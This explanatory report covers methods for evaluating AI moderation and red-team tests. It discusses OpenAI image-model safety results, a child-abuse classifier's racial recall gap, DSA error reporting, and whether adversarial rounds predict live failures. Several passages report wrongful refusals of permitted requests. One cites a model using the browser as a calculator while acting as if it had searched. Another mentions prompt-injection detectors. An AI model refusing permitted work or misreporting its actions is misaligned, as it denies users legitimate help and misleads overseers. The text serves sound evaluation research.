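Running the old version again removes most of these difficulties. All three versions received the same prompts, which allowed OpenAI to compare them prompt by prompt with an exact McNemar test. The test ignores every prompt on which two versions had the same outcome. Let *b* be the number of prompts on which only the old version showed a violating image, and *c* the number on which only the new one did. If the versions were equally safe, each of these prompts would be as likely to fall in one group as in the other, like a coin toss. The test calculates how often chance would produce a split at least as uneven as the real one:

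*p* = 2 × P(X ≤ the smaller of *b* and *c*), where X is the number of heads in *b* + *c* fair coin tosses

In an invented example, a split of 20 to 10 gives *p* = 0.10, above the usual threshold of 0.05, while 22 to 8 gives *p* = 0.016. The thousands of prompts that both versions handled safely do not affect either result.

Both new versions produced safe images significantly more often than Images 2.0, and the moderation system had to block significantly fewer images. No difference in the share of violating images shown was significant, overall or in any category. The results therefore support the claim that the generator improved, but they don't show that fewer violating images reach the user. They also don't rule out a reduction, since Sunburst's rate was a third lower than that of Images 2.0 and a larger test might have confirmed the difference.

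The results by category are even less certain. In the extremism category, Images 2.0 showed violating images 2.56% of the time, and both new versions did so 0% of the time. All the percentages in that category are consistent with a set of just 39 prompts, which would make the difference a single image. OpenAI also made 60 comparisons without adjusting the significance threshold for that number, so about three would be expected to pass it by chance if nothing had changed.

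Flare produced fewer violating images than Images 2.0, but estimated recall was almost the same for both and slightly higher for Sunburst. These figures don't repeat the pattern from thinking mode, but they are only weak evidence against the idea that safer generators leave harder cases, because the three versions differed much less than instant and thinking mode did.

Arab48's *"تشات جي بي تي" يحصل على أدوات جديدة لإنشاء الصور المتحركة وتحريرها* (2026), an Arabic news report on the next release, Images 2.6, gives results from OpenAI's card for 3,077 prompts designed to elicit violations. Violating images got past the safeguards 1.72% of the time with the new Sunburst and 2.14% with the new Flare. OpenAI compared the new versions with their Images 2.5 counterparts and found no significant overall difference. A reader who only compared the headline rates with September's 1.09% and 1.41% could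 instead conclude that the product had become about half again as risky in two months.

Images 2.6 can also make short animations. These may contain a violation in the movement or order of the frames even when each frame is harmless by itself, and Arab48 reports that OpenAI admitted such violations remain difficult to detect. A test set of still images cannot measure how well a system detects them, however hard its prompts are.

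OpenAI repeats in each of these cards that the rates do not describe live traffic. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), people create 4 billion images a week with its products. Few users write prompts like the ones in the test, so there is no basis for applying April's 0.87% to that total and estimating about 35 million violating images a week. But even a rate a thousand times lower would mean about 35,000 a week, so the low rates on hard sets do not prove that the real number is small.

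### Three sources of prompts, three different scores

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), an older card, gives the most direct comparison between adversarial and realistic prompts. It reports results for GPT-4o's built-in image generator on prompts from three sources. Outside testers wrote thousands of adversarial conversations by hand. OpenAI automatically generated thousands more to probe each part of its policy. The remaining prompts reflected real-world scenarios and were chosen to approximate the distribution in live use.

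OpenAI scored the system with only its prompt and image blocking, and then with the chat model's own refusals added. The table converts the scores into failure rates. The system makes a wrongful refusal, the equivalent of a false alarm, when it turns down a request that the policy permits.

| Source of prompts | Unsafe output, blocking only | Unsafe output, with refusals | Wrongful refusal, blocking only | Wrongful refusal, with refusals |
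|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testers | 4.5% | 2.9% | 5.9% | 14.4% |
| Automated generation | 3.1% | 2.5% | 10.1% | 17.0% |
| Real-world scenarios | 7.1% | 6.8% | 0.4% | 0.7% |

The realistic prompts caused more unsafe output than the adversarial ones, and more than twice as much once the chat model could refuse. The adversarial sets overstated wrongful refusals, which were roughly 15 to 25 times as common on them as on the realistic prompts. Adversarial writers tend to write permitted requests that come close to breaking the rules, which a cautious system refuses, while most ordinary permitted requests are nowhere near breaking them.

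The choice of prompts also affects what an operator would conclude about the refusals. On the testers' adversarial prompts, the refusals prevented about a third of the unsafe outputs but more than doubled the wrongful refusals. On the realistic prompts, they barely changed either rate. An operator who saw only the adversarial results might spend a long time adjusting a refusal layer that made little difference in ordinary use.

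OpenAI took the similar scores on human and synthetic prompts as additional evidence that its policies worked consistently. The similarity suggests that a model can substitute for human testers, at least for measuring overall rates. The scores agreed less closely within categories. On erotic content, blocking alone let through unsafe output for 2.9% of the human prompts and 1.0% of the synthetic ones. Two adversarial sources can also agree with each other while both differ from what users write, as they did here.

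OpenAI drew its realistic examples from safety categories, and most image requests aren't sensitive, so the 6.8% failure rate doesn't apply to image requests overall. The card also doesn't give the number of realistic examples, so it's hard to tell how precise the rate is. The differences in wrongful refusals are probably too large for sampling error to explain.

### Offline and online results for one classifier

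A company can avoid unrealistic prompts by testing a moderation system on real content. In November 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a model card for a classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse (CSAM). The card distinguishes offline tests, which use a fixed collection of labelled images, from online tests, which use images from live services.

OpenAI's offline test needed no generated images because it used data from past cases, to which the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a US organisation that receives reports of child sexual abuse material, gave it controlled access. Every image already had a label, so the test could measure recall, the share of abusive images detected, both overall and for different groups of children. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, highlight the most troubling result: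 the main signal detected 61.3% of abusive images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. If the test images resemble those the system encounters in use, abusive images of Black children are considerably more likely to go undetected.

In the online results, human reviewers confirmed that 72% of the production images the classifier flagged were previously unknown abuse material, according to El Observador's *OpenAI lanza una herramienta gratuita para detectar material de abuso infantil*. That is high precision for such a rare violation. Business Standard's *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings* adds that the new classifier would send reviewers 48% fewer images than OpenAI's existing system while finding about as many abusive ones.

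The company also reported that flagged images were about twice as likely as before to contain abuse. This follows from the previous result, so it isn't separate evidence. If the old system flagged 1,000 images and the new one flags 520 with the same number of real violations, precision rises by a factor of 1,000/520, or 1.9. If the 72% precision figure comes from the same comparison, the old system's precision was about 37%.

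Reviewers who see only flagged images can't count the abusive images that the classifier missed. The comparison with the existing system helps a little, because it shows that the new system finds roughly as many abusive images, but both could miss the same ones. A classifier could reach 72% precision online and still miss more than a third of the images of one group of children, which only the offline test would reveal. But the offline test uses past cases, so it includes only material that somebody had already found.

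Rodriguez and colleagues praise OpenAI for publishing the gap and expect it to investigate the causes. They note that US racial categories do not measure physical appearance, so the groups in the test may only roughly indicate what the classifier has trouble recognising. Whether competing classifiers do better is unknown, because their developers publish no such cards. Rodriguez and colleagues think that fear of criticism or legal liability is a major reason they don't, and that similar gaps probably exist in those products.

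## How can a tester check that a harder round still predicts real failures?

To check a harder round against real failures, a tester first needs a list of violations that the moderation system missed. Nobody has a complete list, so the tester has to build a partial one. The tester can then compare the kinds of failure in the round with those on the list, and check whether the round's scores predict later failures. A platform can do all this with its own records. Outsiders have far less data, although EU law now requires large platforms to publish some error rates.

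### Where to find real failures

The best source of misses is a random sample of the content that the system passed. People label each item under the written policy, with some flagged items mixed in so that they can't guess the system's decision. Labelling a random sample of flagged content in the same way finds the false alarms. The main drawback is cost, because almost all passed content is harmless and people must label many items to find each miss. Even a low rate of labelling mistakes can also produce more false misses than real ones, so a second person should read every apparent miss.

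User reports reveal misses much faster, but people report only what they see, recognise and object to. A stranger who receives a threat will probably report it, but an advertisement for drugs may go unreported because the seller and the buyers both want it to stay up. Some reports are also false. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, point out that anyone can flag content without a concrete reason, possibly with malicious intent.

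Appeals mainly reveal false alarms, since people appeal when a platform removes their posts. Davy gives an example from Meta's published figures in *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*. In late 2024, Meta's enforcement actions against nudity and sexual activity roughly doubled in one quarter, to 66.6 million. Appeals stayed level, but successful appeals more than doubled. Meta had probably acted against more permitted posts than before, but these figures don't measure its precision, because willingness to appeal varies between people and between groups.

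Disputes that reach an outside body are an even more selective group, because few people take a case that far unless they expect to win. According to eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*, out-of-court bodies overturned platforms' decisions in 52% of the disputes they resolved, but that figure can't be used as the error rate for all moderation decisions.

One confirmed report shows that a kind of failure happens on the platform, but only a random sample can measure how common it is. The generator shouldn't see the failures the tester will check it against. For example, if the test's seeds came from posts that users reported in spring, the check should use failures from summer onward.

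### What EU law makes platforms publish

The Digital Services Act, an EU law on online services, requires platforms to publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error of the automated means" they use for moderation. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU have to break these down by official language. Since July 2025, platforms have had to report accuracy, precision and recall for each type of moderation system, using the template in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024). Davy's criticism that the law doesn't require precision and recall is therefore partly out of date. Platforms also have to report how many decisions they reversed after complaints, and how many new restrictions they imposed because of a complaint, some of which are for violations they admit they missed.

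However, the template doesn't specify which items a platform should measure these figures on, and the choice matters a lot. Wei and colleagues built a simple ten-keyword filter and ran it on 1.7 million mostly harmless comments from news sites. The filter was almost 95% accurate but caught only 33% of the toxic comments.

Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, examined the first reports under the new template from eight large platforms, covering July to December 2025. The table gives some of the figures that the platforms reported. If a platform measured accuracy *A*, precision *P* and recall *r* on the same items, the three figures also imply how many of those items broke the rules:

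Share of violating items = (1 − *A*) / (1 + *r*/*P* − 2*r*)

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violating items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube, user content | 98.92% | 86.35% | 0.15% | 1.1% |
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | 1% or less |
| X | 98.84% | 99.8% | 98.65% | 75% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | 96% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | over 100% |

The figures for YouTube and Facebook fit a sample of ordinary content, in which violations are rare. Those for X and TikTok fit collections in which most items broke the rules, perhaps because moderators had already reviewed them. Such a collection would leave out violations that nobody noticed, so TikTok's 93.8% and Facebook's 52% don't show which platform misses less. No single set of items could produce Snapchat's three figures, which may be averages over several systems. YouTube's recall of 0.15% for user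 content is hard to reconcile with the 99.96% it reported for advertisements, unless it calculated them differently.

Better reports would still be of limited use for checking a test, because the template breaks down error rates by system and language but not by kind of violation. The reporting requirement may help indirectly, because a platform that estimates recall properly has to label a random sample of the content it let through, and its testers can use the same sample.

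### How many misses does a sample imply?

Suppose people label 5,000 randomly chosen passed items and find four violations. That is 0.08%, so a million passed items would contain about 800 misses. The 95% interval runs from roughly 220 to 2,050 misses per million. A sample of 5,000 would have only a 2.5% chance of containing four or more violations at the lower rate, and the same chance of containing four or fewer at the upper rate.

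This makes recall uncertain too. If the system correctly flags 3,200 violations for every million items it passes, the best estimate of its recall is 3,200 / (3,200 + 800), or 80%, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 61% to 94%. Even if the sample contained no violations, a million passed items could still contain about 600.

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) also applies the exact method to an old result in which Anthropic's Claude 2 gave harmful replies to 4 of 328 test prompts, and gets an interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. That sample was about one-fifteenth the size of the example's, but in both cases the upper end of the interval is roughly nine times the lower. For rare events, relative precision depends almost entirely on how many failures the tester finds. To estimate a rate of 0.08% to within a fifth of its value, people would have to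 label about 120,000 random items and would find about 96 misses.

Testers can label less content if they sample more heavily where misses are likely. In systems that score content, misses are often concentrated just below the flagging threshold. Wei and colleagues divide passed content into bands by a classifier's score, label a random sample from each band, and weight each band's result by its size. With a poor classifier, the tester needs more labels, but the estimate stays unbiased because people still decide every label.

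In the invented example below, the tester again labels 5,000 items from a million that the system passed.

| | Near the threshold | All other passed content |
|---|---|---|
| Passed items | 50,000 | 950,000 |
| Misses among them | 600 | 200 |
| Labels in a simple random sample | 250 | 4,750 |
| Labels when sampling more near the threshold | 1,400 | 3,600 |
| Items each of those labels stands for | 36 | 264 |

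If *N* is the number of passed items in a band, *q* the share of them that are misses and *n* the number of labels, the typical error in the estimated total is:

Standard error = √(sum over bands of *N*² × *q*(1 − *q*) / *n*)

The uncertainty in the estimate is about 400 misses for the simple random sample and 272 for the other sample. A simple random sample would need about 10,800 labels to match that lower uncertainty. In practice, the savings in labels have been smaller. When Wei and colleagues estimated the share of personal attacks among visible comments on six Reddit forums, their method needed 15% to 42% fewer labels than random sampling.

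Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the content far from the threshold. It contains a quarter of the misses but contributes 71% of the variance (the square of the standard error), because each miss found there adds 264 to the estimate. If a tester skipped that content to save time, the estimate would be 600 misses and would leave out the 200 that the system passed with confidence. These could include new slang, or posts in a language the system handles badly, and the system's own scores are least useful for finding them. Scores from a different classifier are better, because it may not miss the same content. A separate classifier can also provide scores when the system being tested is a language model that returns only a verdict.

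### Overlap in both directions

Once the tester has a collection of real failures, people can sort both these and the round's failures into types, such as threats that depend on an earlier message or permitted posts that quote a slur. The tester can then calculate what share of the real types the round covers and what share of the round's types anyone has seen in live traffic.

In this invented example, the tester knows of 20 types of real failure.

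| Round | Attack success rate | Types in the round | Also seen in live traffic | Share of real types covered | Share of the round's types seen live |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 16 | 12 | 60% | 75% |
| 2 | 45% | 18 | 13 | 65% | 72% |
| 3 | 62% | 15 | 6 | 30% | 40% |
| 4 | 78% | 12 | 3 | 15% | 25% |

The second round is harder than the first and resembles real failures just as closely. In the third round, the success rate keeps rising but both shares fall sharply, which suggests that the generator is mostly repeating an approach that works.

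Either share can mislead by itself. A round made of a thousand versions of one common failure would score 100% in the last column while covering only one of the 20 real types. A huge round that included everything imaginable could cover all 20 and still consist mostly of things no user does. Counting types also gives common and rare ones equal weight, so the tester should calculate what portion of real misses the covered types account for. The three types left in round 4 could make up half of all real misses or almost none.

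The result depends on how finely people divide the types. If "coded language" is a single type, almost any round will cover it. The people sorting the items should fix the categories before they see the round, and they shouldn't know which items came from users.

A type of miss may occur in live traffic even if nobody has seen it there. If it makes up 5% of real misses, a sample containing four misses has only a 19% chance of including it. The tester would need 59 misses for a 95% chance, which means labelling about 74,000 passed items at the rate in the earlier example. User reports are useful despite their bias, because a single confirmed report is enough to show that a type exists.

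Software can also measure how similar a test set is to other texts, but the result's meaning depends on which texts are chosen for comparison. Kaur compared two well-known sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 ordinary chatbot queries. Prompts within the test sets were more than three times as similar to one another as they were to the real queries. Kaur notes that this shows only that the sets don't represent ordinary use. An adversarial set could differ greatly from ordinary use and still resemble real attacks, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to check this. A platform could build one from its own confirmed failures.

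### Do a round's scores forecast later failures?

A round that resembles past failures may still be a poor guide to future ones. To find out, a tester can treat its scores as a forecast:

1. Run several systems, or several versions of one system, on the round.
2. Record each one's miss rate and false alarm rate by category, along with the date, the policy and the thresholds, and don't revise them afterwards.
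3. Let the systems judge live traffic for a few months without changing them. Only one has to act on its verdicts, and the others can run in the background.
4. Collect confirmed failures for every system with the same sampling method.
5. Check whether the round put the systems in the right order in each category, and whether it did better than simply assuming that last quarter's real failure rates would continue.

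No one appears to have published such a check for successive rounds of a moderation test. The closest example comes from a team at OpenAI and concerns chat models' replies. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of forecasting how often a new model would misbehave. One used hard prompts from real conversations in which earlier models had failed. For the other, the researchers took a random sample of recent conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. They finalized their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the production results, and made similar comparisons for earlier releases after the fact.

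Among kinds of prohibited content whose real frequency changed by at least half, the hard prompts predicted the direction of the change correctly 54% of the time, little better than chance, compared with 92% for replayed traffic. These percentages are consistent with 7 and 12 correct predictions out of 13, so the exact gap is uncertain. Still, the hard prompts all came from real users, and choosing them for difficulty seems to have removed most of their predictive value. Prompts that a generator has rewritten over several rounds would face the same problem and might also be unrealistic.

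For GPT-5.4, replaying traffic gave more accurate forecasts than assuming no change did in 11 of 20 categories, but it was no better on average. The worst forecast was for how often the model used the web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The researchers expected this in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies and found it in 35.2. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the live service, which engineers could fix. The same automated grader judged both the forecasts and the outcomes, so its consistent mistakes would not show up as forecasting errors.

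Replaying past traffic should be easier in moderation, because a stored post doesn't need a new reply. The operator can run the new version on last month's posts and have people label a sample of them, including posts on which the old and new versions agree. If a harder round can't improve on the replay's forecast of failures, its score adds little to what the operator already knows about live traffic. Outsiders can try replaying public data. Williams and colleagues did this with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, and their predictions of which of two models would do better were correct 63.9% of the time.

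A successful forecast is weak evidence if it covers only a few systems. A round that ranks systems at random has a one-in-six chance of ordering three correctly and a one-in-24 chance of ordering four correctly. Versions of one product often share weaknesses, so they provide less evidence than unrelated systems. The outcomes are also noisy. If one system misses four items in a sample of 5,000 and another misses seven in a sample of the same size, two equally good systems would show a gap at least that large about 55% of the time.

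Users change while the tester waits, so a new slang term or fraud campaign could make a good forecast look wrong. Williams and colleagues found that, for the typical category, misbehaviour rates varied more while a single model was in service than from one model to the next, although OpenAI's own adjustments to the service may explain some of that. Repairs can also make a good forecast look wrong, since an operator who fixes everything a round exposes will prevent the failures it predicted. The frozen scores should therefore come from the version that goes live, after any repairs.

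The tester should also look for kinds of failure that the forecast left out. After GPT-5.4's release, Williams and colleagues searched production conversations for new kinds of misbehaviour and found none. The forecast and the search can both miss very rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cautions that testing before release can't anticipate every future failure.

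### Coverage against difficulty

Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook describes two ways to divide 50 hours of testing. Fifty people could each spend an hour on a wide range of attacks, or five experts could each spend ten hours on a single kind. The broad approach represents the possible attacks better, while the deep one produces harder items, which can distinguish between systems that both handle the easy ones. According to the textbook, neither approach is better in general.

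I would put coverage first for predicting real failures, and adversarial rounds tend to reduce it. Each round builds on whatever succeeded in the last, so the generator keeps probing the same few weaknesses unless the tester stops it. The tester can do so with a written specification that sets a minimum number of items and a range of difficulty for every category. With 1,000 items and 20 known types of failure, for example, the tester could reserve 25 items for each type and let the generator use the other 500 wherever the system seems weakest.

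Twenty-five items can reveal a common weakness but cannot rule one out, because a system that makes no errors on them could still fail on up to 11% of similar items. Types that cause serious harm should therefore get more items, even if they are rare in live traffic. The specification should also set aside items for permitted posts that look like violations.

The textbook's longer-term solution is an item bank, a large pool of test items whose difficulty the tester has already measured on many systems. A tester can draw evenly from every category for a broad check, or take only hard items from one category to study a known weakness. The bank saves effort as long as the measured difficulties stay accurate. Slang goes out of date and developers train on published items, so the tester of a moderation system needs to replace items regularly with new ones from live traffic. Google similarly advises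 testers to start from examples as close as possible to what the system would receive in production.

### When to continue, stop or relabel

Before the first round, the tester should write down the rules for deciding whether to continue, because a rising success rate makes it tempting to carry on. For the same reason, Kaur recommends publishing the categories, sampling method and decision criteria in advance.

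Each report should include the easier rounds alongside the latest one. In the invented example, someone who saw only round 4 would learn about three of the 20 real types. The tester should also run at least one old, unchanged system on every new round, as OpenAI did with Images 2.0, to separate changes in the test from changes in the product.

If a tester divides the items into one set for repairs and another for measurement, all variants of a seed should go in the same set. Otherwise a system can do well by recognising variants of posts used to repair it. Variants also provide less information than the same number of independent items. With *m* variants per seed and a correlation of ρ between their results, the effective number of items is the actual number divided by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. For example, 1,000 items from 40 seeds with a correlation of 0.1 are equivalent to about 294 independent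 items.

The tester should keep one generator out of the repair process, as OpenAI did with the held-out attacker in its test of GPT-6 Astra. That generator's output may still resemble the text used for repair, so the tester also needs text from real users. Shire and Kim (2026) show in *PIDS-Bench* how much this can matter for detectors of prompt injection, which is text written to override a language model's instructions. They froze their test sets, fixed each detector's threshold beforehand and kept related items on the same side of the split. Training on difficult harmless examples nearly eliminated false alarms on prompts they had curated for the test, but the false alarm rate on harmless prompts from outside collections remained far above the 10% target.

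The last rule sets the point at which a round stops counting as evidence about live traffic. A tester might stop counting a round when fewer than half of its types have appeared among real failures, or when its forecast is no better than one based on last quarter's real rates. The exact cut-offs are a matter of judgement and should allow for how many real failures the tester has collected. Rounds 3 and 4 in the example would fail under the first cut-off. The tester could stop after round 2, or keep going and label the later rounds a stress test, which looks for faults under extreme conditions and doesn't predict how often users will cause them. If users later start posting what round 4 contained, the tester can count that round as evidence again, and the dated record will show that the test found the problem first.
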